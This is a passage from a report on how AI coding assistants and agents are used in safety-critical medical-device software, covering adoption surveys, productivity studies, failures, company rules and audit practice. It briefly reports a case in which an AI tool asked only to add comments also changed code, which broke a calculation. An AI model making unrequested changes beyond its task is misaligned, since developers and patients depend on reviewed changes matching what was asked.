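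Black Duck (2025), which sells software security tools, published a survey of 785 development and security professionals conducted by the research firm Censuswide in June 2025. Of these, 89.3% said their organisations used AI coding assistants. This figure does not measure how much of the code in their safety functions is AI-generated.

A quarter of the organisations prohibited AI assistants, but developers in most of these used them anyway. Black Duck gives the share as 75% in its written account, while Corey Hamilton, the report's principal researcher, said about 70% in an accompanying interview. Either figure comes to about 18% of all organisations, which matches the company's press release. If the 89.3% of organisations using assistants includes these, then developers used them in about 95% of the organisations that allowed them and about 72% of those that banned them.

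A ban therefore seems to reduce use only modestly, and it makes the remaining use harder to see. If a developer at the infusion pump's manufacturer pastes in a function from a personal chatbot account, the company's gateway records nothing and version control shows the function as the developer's own work. Having no policy can also make use harder to see. MedTech Intelligence's *Why Gen AI is a Win for MedTech* warns that capable engineers will find their own tools if nobody tells them which ones they may use.

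RunSafe Security, which sells protection for embedded software, surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany. Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality* reports that 83.5% had deployed AI-generated code in production, including in medical devices, vehicles and industrial control systems. Only 80.5% said they used AI tools in development, so some respondents may have counted code from suppliers or earlier projects.

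The production figure includes limited use, so it could include a respondent whose only AI-written code is one logging function. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that testing was the most common use, at 28%, ahead of code generation at 19%. It also reports that 96% were confident they could find vulnerabilities in AI-generated code with their existing tools. That confidence looks optimistic, given the gaps that Morkonda and colleagues found in CodeQL's standard queries.

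A later Black Duck survey of more than 800 enterprise software engineers and operations staff found 97% adoption, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck State of AI-Powered Software Development Report Released*. However, the survey concerned business software in general.

### Where the tools saved time

ZEISS Digital Innovation, which develops medical software for clients, published one of the few measured comparisons. *Can Microsoft GitHub Copilot Enhance the Productivity of Medical Software Development?*, by Julian Massing and David Klusoczki, describes two teams of equal seniority that built the same program, one with GitHub Copilot and an internal chatbot and the other without either. The assisted team spent 23% less time on development and test automation and 38% less on writing test cases, and its code was less complex.

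The program was a basic customer-management system, which needs none of the risk analysis or safety documentation that a medical device does. ZEISS therefore also gave Copilot to three teams working on existing medical products with large codebases. Nearly all the negative feedback came from such projects. Copilot consistently gave wrong answers about DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and one developer complained that it wrote unit tests for a different framework from the one the team used.

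ZEISS put the overall gain at 10–15% per developer, the same range it quotes from the consultancy Bain for software engineering in general. Project data collected over three or four months showed some improvement, but less than the developers' own ratings suggested. This gap is a reason for caution about the many accounts that rely on impressions alone. Copilot has become much more capable since its early versions, so current tools may handle DICOM better.

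*Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) describes a five-month evaluation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 500 participants. In the surveys, 89.4% of developers said that the agent contributed moderately or significantly to their efficiency, while 50.9% had high or very high trust in its output. The six surveys received only 405 of a possible 3,000 responses (13.5%), and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply. The projects were also not necessarily safety-critical.

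The evaluation also notes that code-related tasks take up only 30–40% of a software project's time, which limits how much time faster coding can save. If an agent cut the time spent on those tasks by 23%, as in ZEISS's experiment, the whole project would take 7–9% less time. Even an agent that wrote all the code instantly would leave at least 60% of the work. In a medical device project, much of the rest is requirements, risk analysis and documentation.

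ZEISS has since tried to speed up some of this other work. ZEISS Digital Innovation's *The next Level of Software Development in Regulated Industries enabled by GenAI* (2026) describes a system of agents that reads a program and its existing tests, finds paths that the tests miss, and proposes new ones. The system worked on projects in Python, C++ and TypeScript. Senior developers accepted 85% of the proposed tests, and the model cost about €0.50 per accepted test.

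That price leaves out the developers' time. If a developer costs €60 an hour and takes five minutes to check a test, review costs €5 per proposed test, or about €5.90 per accepted test, which is almost twelve times the model's fee. The system aims to raise coverage, but a test that raises coverage would not necessarily expose a fault.

A second ZEISS prototype drafts regulatory documents one chapter at a time. Based on early results, ZEISS expects it to automate about half the work and save around €1 million over 2,000 documents, or €500 each. Someone must still check that each document describes the software correctly.

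### Where the time went

Developers who save time writing code often spend some of it checking that code. Innolitics, which develops regulated software with coding agents, advises manufacturers to allow extra time for code review and static analysis, because an agent may break conventions it has no information about. Neither Innolitics nor ZEISS gives a figure for the added review time. If a feature normally takes ten hours to write and two to review, a 23% saving on the writing frees 2.3 hours. If the review then takes twice as long, the net saving is 18 minutes.

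In a pilot at the car parts supplier AUMOVIO, Zinovyeva and colleagues had nine volunteers use their assistant for two weeks on live C and C++ projects. The assistant could write code, edit it, or check it against the company's rules. Four of the developers used it daily and four rarely. On average, the developers rated the productivity gain at 4.67 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint.

Zinovyeva and colleagues emphasise that developers used the checking tool most, but it received only four votes, against three each for writing and editing. Some developers also ran the checker on code that people had written. This finding is more useful, because it means a company could get some benefit from such a tool even if it banned AI-generated code in its most critical functions.

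The developers did not trust the generated code completely. When asked how often it followed the rules, one developer answered "always", five "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never". The researchers collected no usage data and did not record how much of the code went into the product or how much developers edited it first. Six of the eight authors worked for Amazon Web Services, which hosts the models that the assistant used.

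The split between daily and occasional users may reflect different tasks or different temperaments. Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, identify two opposite risks: engineers of safety-critical systems may rely too much on language models or reject them without good reason. A manufacturer that measures only how many developers have adopted a tool would miss overreliance and might make it worse.

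Developers also spend more of their time at the start of the project. Jama Software, which sells requirements management tools, points out that a model makes dozens of unstated decisions when it writes a feature. An agent that connects the pump to a hospital server must choose how long to wait for a reply, how often to try again and what the pump does in the meantime. Under DO-178C, such decisions are "derived requirements", which developers must send back to the safety assessment because they may create hazards that nobody had considered. For example, a pump that waits 30 seconds for the server might delay an alarm by the same amount.

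Engineers can specify these details before the agent starts or look for them in the finished code. Human programmers make unstated decisions too, but an agent makes them much faster. Jama Software suggests measuring how much of a product's behaviour doesn't trace to an approved requirement, which would show whether the engineers are keeping up with the agent.

### What went wrong

The StarFish Medical case described earlier is one of the most specific accounts of a failure. An AI tool asked to add comments also restored a duplicate variable, which made a calculation return zero. Russell Haley and Sean Daniel, who develop medical device software at StarFish, do not name the tool, the device or its safety class, or say how the team found the fault. Several ordinary checks could have caught it. A reviewer who compared the two versions would have seen a changed line of code where only comments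 should have changed. If the program was in C, a MISRA checker would normally have flagged the duplicate, because MISRA C does not allow an inner variable to hide an outer one. A manufacturer could also compile the program before and after a comments-only change and confirm that the resulting instructions are identical.

StarFish has also seen AI tools recommend calls to functions that do not exist. Innolitics reports the same problem, as does *AI-Assisted Development*, a chapter in a handbook for clinicians who write software. In C, the compiler or linker will usually reject such a call. In Python, the program may start normally and fail only when it reaches that line, which could be in a rarely used error handler. The handbook advises running the code. For a medical device, this should include running the error handlers.

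The handbook describes wrong clinical formulas as a particular danger, because a model may use one that is close to the right one with no sign of doubt. One example is estimating kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Several formulas exist, and laboratories report creatinine in different units. A level of 88 micromoles per litre is about 1 milligram per decilitre, so code that confuses the units will get the creatinine level wrong by a factor of about 88. The handbook recommends putting the formula and units in the prompt, then checking the code against the published clinical source as well as running the tests.

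It also warns that a change can be correct in one place and wrong in another. For example, an agent might change a shared routine to return a patient's weight in pounds because a new display needs pounds. The display would work, but a dose calculation that still expected kilograms would make the weight error described earlier. Reviewing only the display code would miss this, so the manufacturer must find and retest everything that uses the routine.

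### The rules that companies set

Innolitics has published six rules for its agents. The specification comes first and takes precedence over the code and the prompt, partly because an agent starts each session with no memory of the last one. Code should be simple and have no hidden effects. A function's name, inputs and outputs should make its purpose clear, since the next agent may read little else. Engineers should avoid unnecessary complexity, and the specification should set maximum sizes for functions and modules and limit the number of paths through each function. Even if a change passes every test, it is complete only after someone has reviewed it against its acceptance criteria.

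The size limits are meant to prevent a common waste of time. Innolitics imagines an engineer who submits a change of more than 1,000 lines to fix a problem that needed one line. At the review speed used earlier, 150 lines an hour, reading that change would take almost seven hours. If the specification sets a limit in advance, an agent that can't meet it should report the difficulty so a person can decide whether the feature is worth the extra code.

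Yujan Shrestha, a co-founder of the company, explains the preference for simple code with a model in Innolitics' *Frustrated with Slow AI Adoption?* (2026). *D* stands for technical debt, meaning how disorganised the code is, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is so bad that people spend all their time fixing faults. With Shrestha's example values, weekly output is

people: 1 − *D*

AI: 2.6 × (1 − 2*D*)

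The AI works 2.6 times as fast as people on perfect code, but technical debt slows it twice as much. At a debt of 0.1, its output is 2.08, compared with 0.9 for people. The two are equal at a debt of about 0.38, and at 0.4 the AI's output is lower, at 0.52 compared with 0.6. The AI also adds debt 5.2 times as fast as people do, so a team that didn't regularly clean up its code could gain at first and lose later.

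Shrestha admits the numbers are made up, so the break-even point has no practical meaning. The model may still explain why Copilot helped ZEISS developers with a new program but disappointed them on large existing ones. ZEISS itself suspects another reason, that Copilot had seen too few examples of medical standards. Shrestha also claims gains of 30–80% for teams with clean code and strong reviews, but gives no measurements.

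StarFish, Innolitics and the clinicians' handbook all restrict what developers may use AI for, but they draw the line in different places:

| Source | Suitable uses | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| StarFish Medical | Unit test templates, compiler errors, descriptions of SOUP, small helper functions | No changes without the developer's knowledge; discard code that the developer does not understand |
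| Innolitics | Heavy use for Class A software, such as logging | Caution in Class B; much less independence for the AI in Class C |
| *AI-Assisted Development* | Routine code, tests for code that a person wrote, changes within one file | Independent checks of clinical formulas; caution with security code and changes across several files |

None of the three completely bans AI from safety-critical code. A stricter policy described earlier bars AI assistants from safety algorithms and medical calculations. *Large Language Model Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* notes that some companies reject language models for development entirely, partly because of concerns about leaks of sensitive data. StarFish's preference for small requests partly addresses this concern, because small requests send less of a client's code to the model's provider.

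Innolitics's restriction by safety class is easy to explain to an auditor, but manufacturers need to apply it carefully. Innolitics gives user interfaces as an example of Class A software, yet a pump that displays the wrong flow rate could lead a nurse to give an overdose. That display code would belong in a higher class unless a safeguard outside the software kept the risk acceptable.

Innolitics also "interviews" its agents with a fixed set of tasks that test whether an agent writes code that compiles, follows the company's conventions, handles unusual inputs and avoids inventing functions. It repeats the tasks whenever a provider updates the model and suggests a measurable pass mark, such as eight out of ten. The interview can show that a model has become worse, but reviews are still needed because an agent that scores eight out of ten fails one task in five.

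### What advisers expect auditors to accept

Few auditors or notified bodies have publicly described how they assess AI-generated code, so much of the advice comes from companies that prepare manufacturers for audits. Innolitics tells manufacturers to document their process rather than every exchange with the AI. In its view, an auditor needs evidence that a qualified person approved the code, that tests verify the requirements and that the company followed its own procedure. Such evidence may be enough to pass an audit, but a session log would help the manufacturer investigate a fault or defend itself in court.

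Advisers disagree about when to write the design records. Kaminski and Jones (2026), in *Writing Code Before Design Controls is Not Only Legal, It's the Future*, argue that neither the FDA's rules nor IEC 62304 prohibits writing code before the company approves the design. They think the rules govern the state of the records when the company releases the device, not the order of the work. They write for Ketryx, which sells compliance software. Jama Software, however, calls evidence assembled afterwards the most expensive and least defensible kind.

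Kaminski and Jones have a point about the order of work, but an agent that writes requirements from finished code can copy the code's mistakes into them, as in the earlier example of the cabin-pressure warning. A manufacturer that lets an agent write a prototype first should still base the requirements on clinical needs and the risk analysis, and change any code that doesn't meet them.

### Failures in the field

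None of these surveys and company accounts reports an injury, recall or accident that investigators traced to AI-generated code in a safety-critical product. StarFish describes its fault as a development problem, not a failure in a patient's device. A third of organisations in RunSafe's survey had experienced a cyber incident involving embedded software in the previous year, but the survey did not attribute these incidents to AI.

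The absence of reported failures is weak evidence that the practice is safe. A medical device can take years to reach patients, so many products that contain agent-written code may have had little use so far. When a device fails, for example by calculating a wrong dose, the public notice usually describes the fault and its effect on patients, but not whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty code.

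Recall totals are unlikely to settle the question either. Jama Software reports that software already caused 19.4% of medical device recalls between 2005 and 2011, up from less than 6% in the 1980s, and that software recalls have kept rising as devices have become more connected. A further increase could come from AI-generated code, more software in each device or better reporting. To separate these causes, investigators would need to know which tool wrote the faulty code, how much similar code was in use and how often comparable human-written code failed. Manufacturers that record which model generated each change could identify the tool for their own products.
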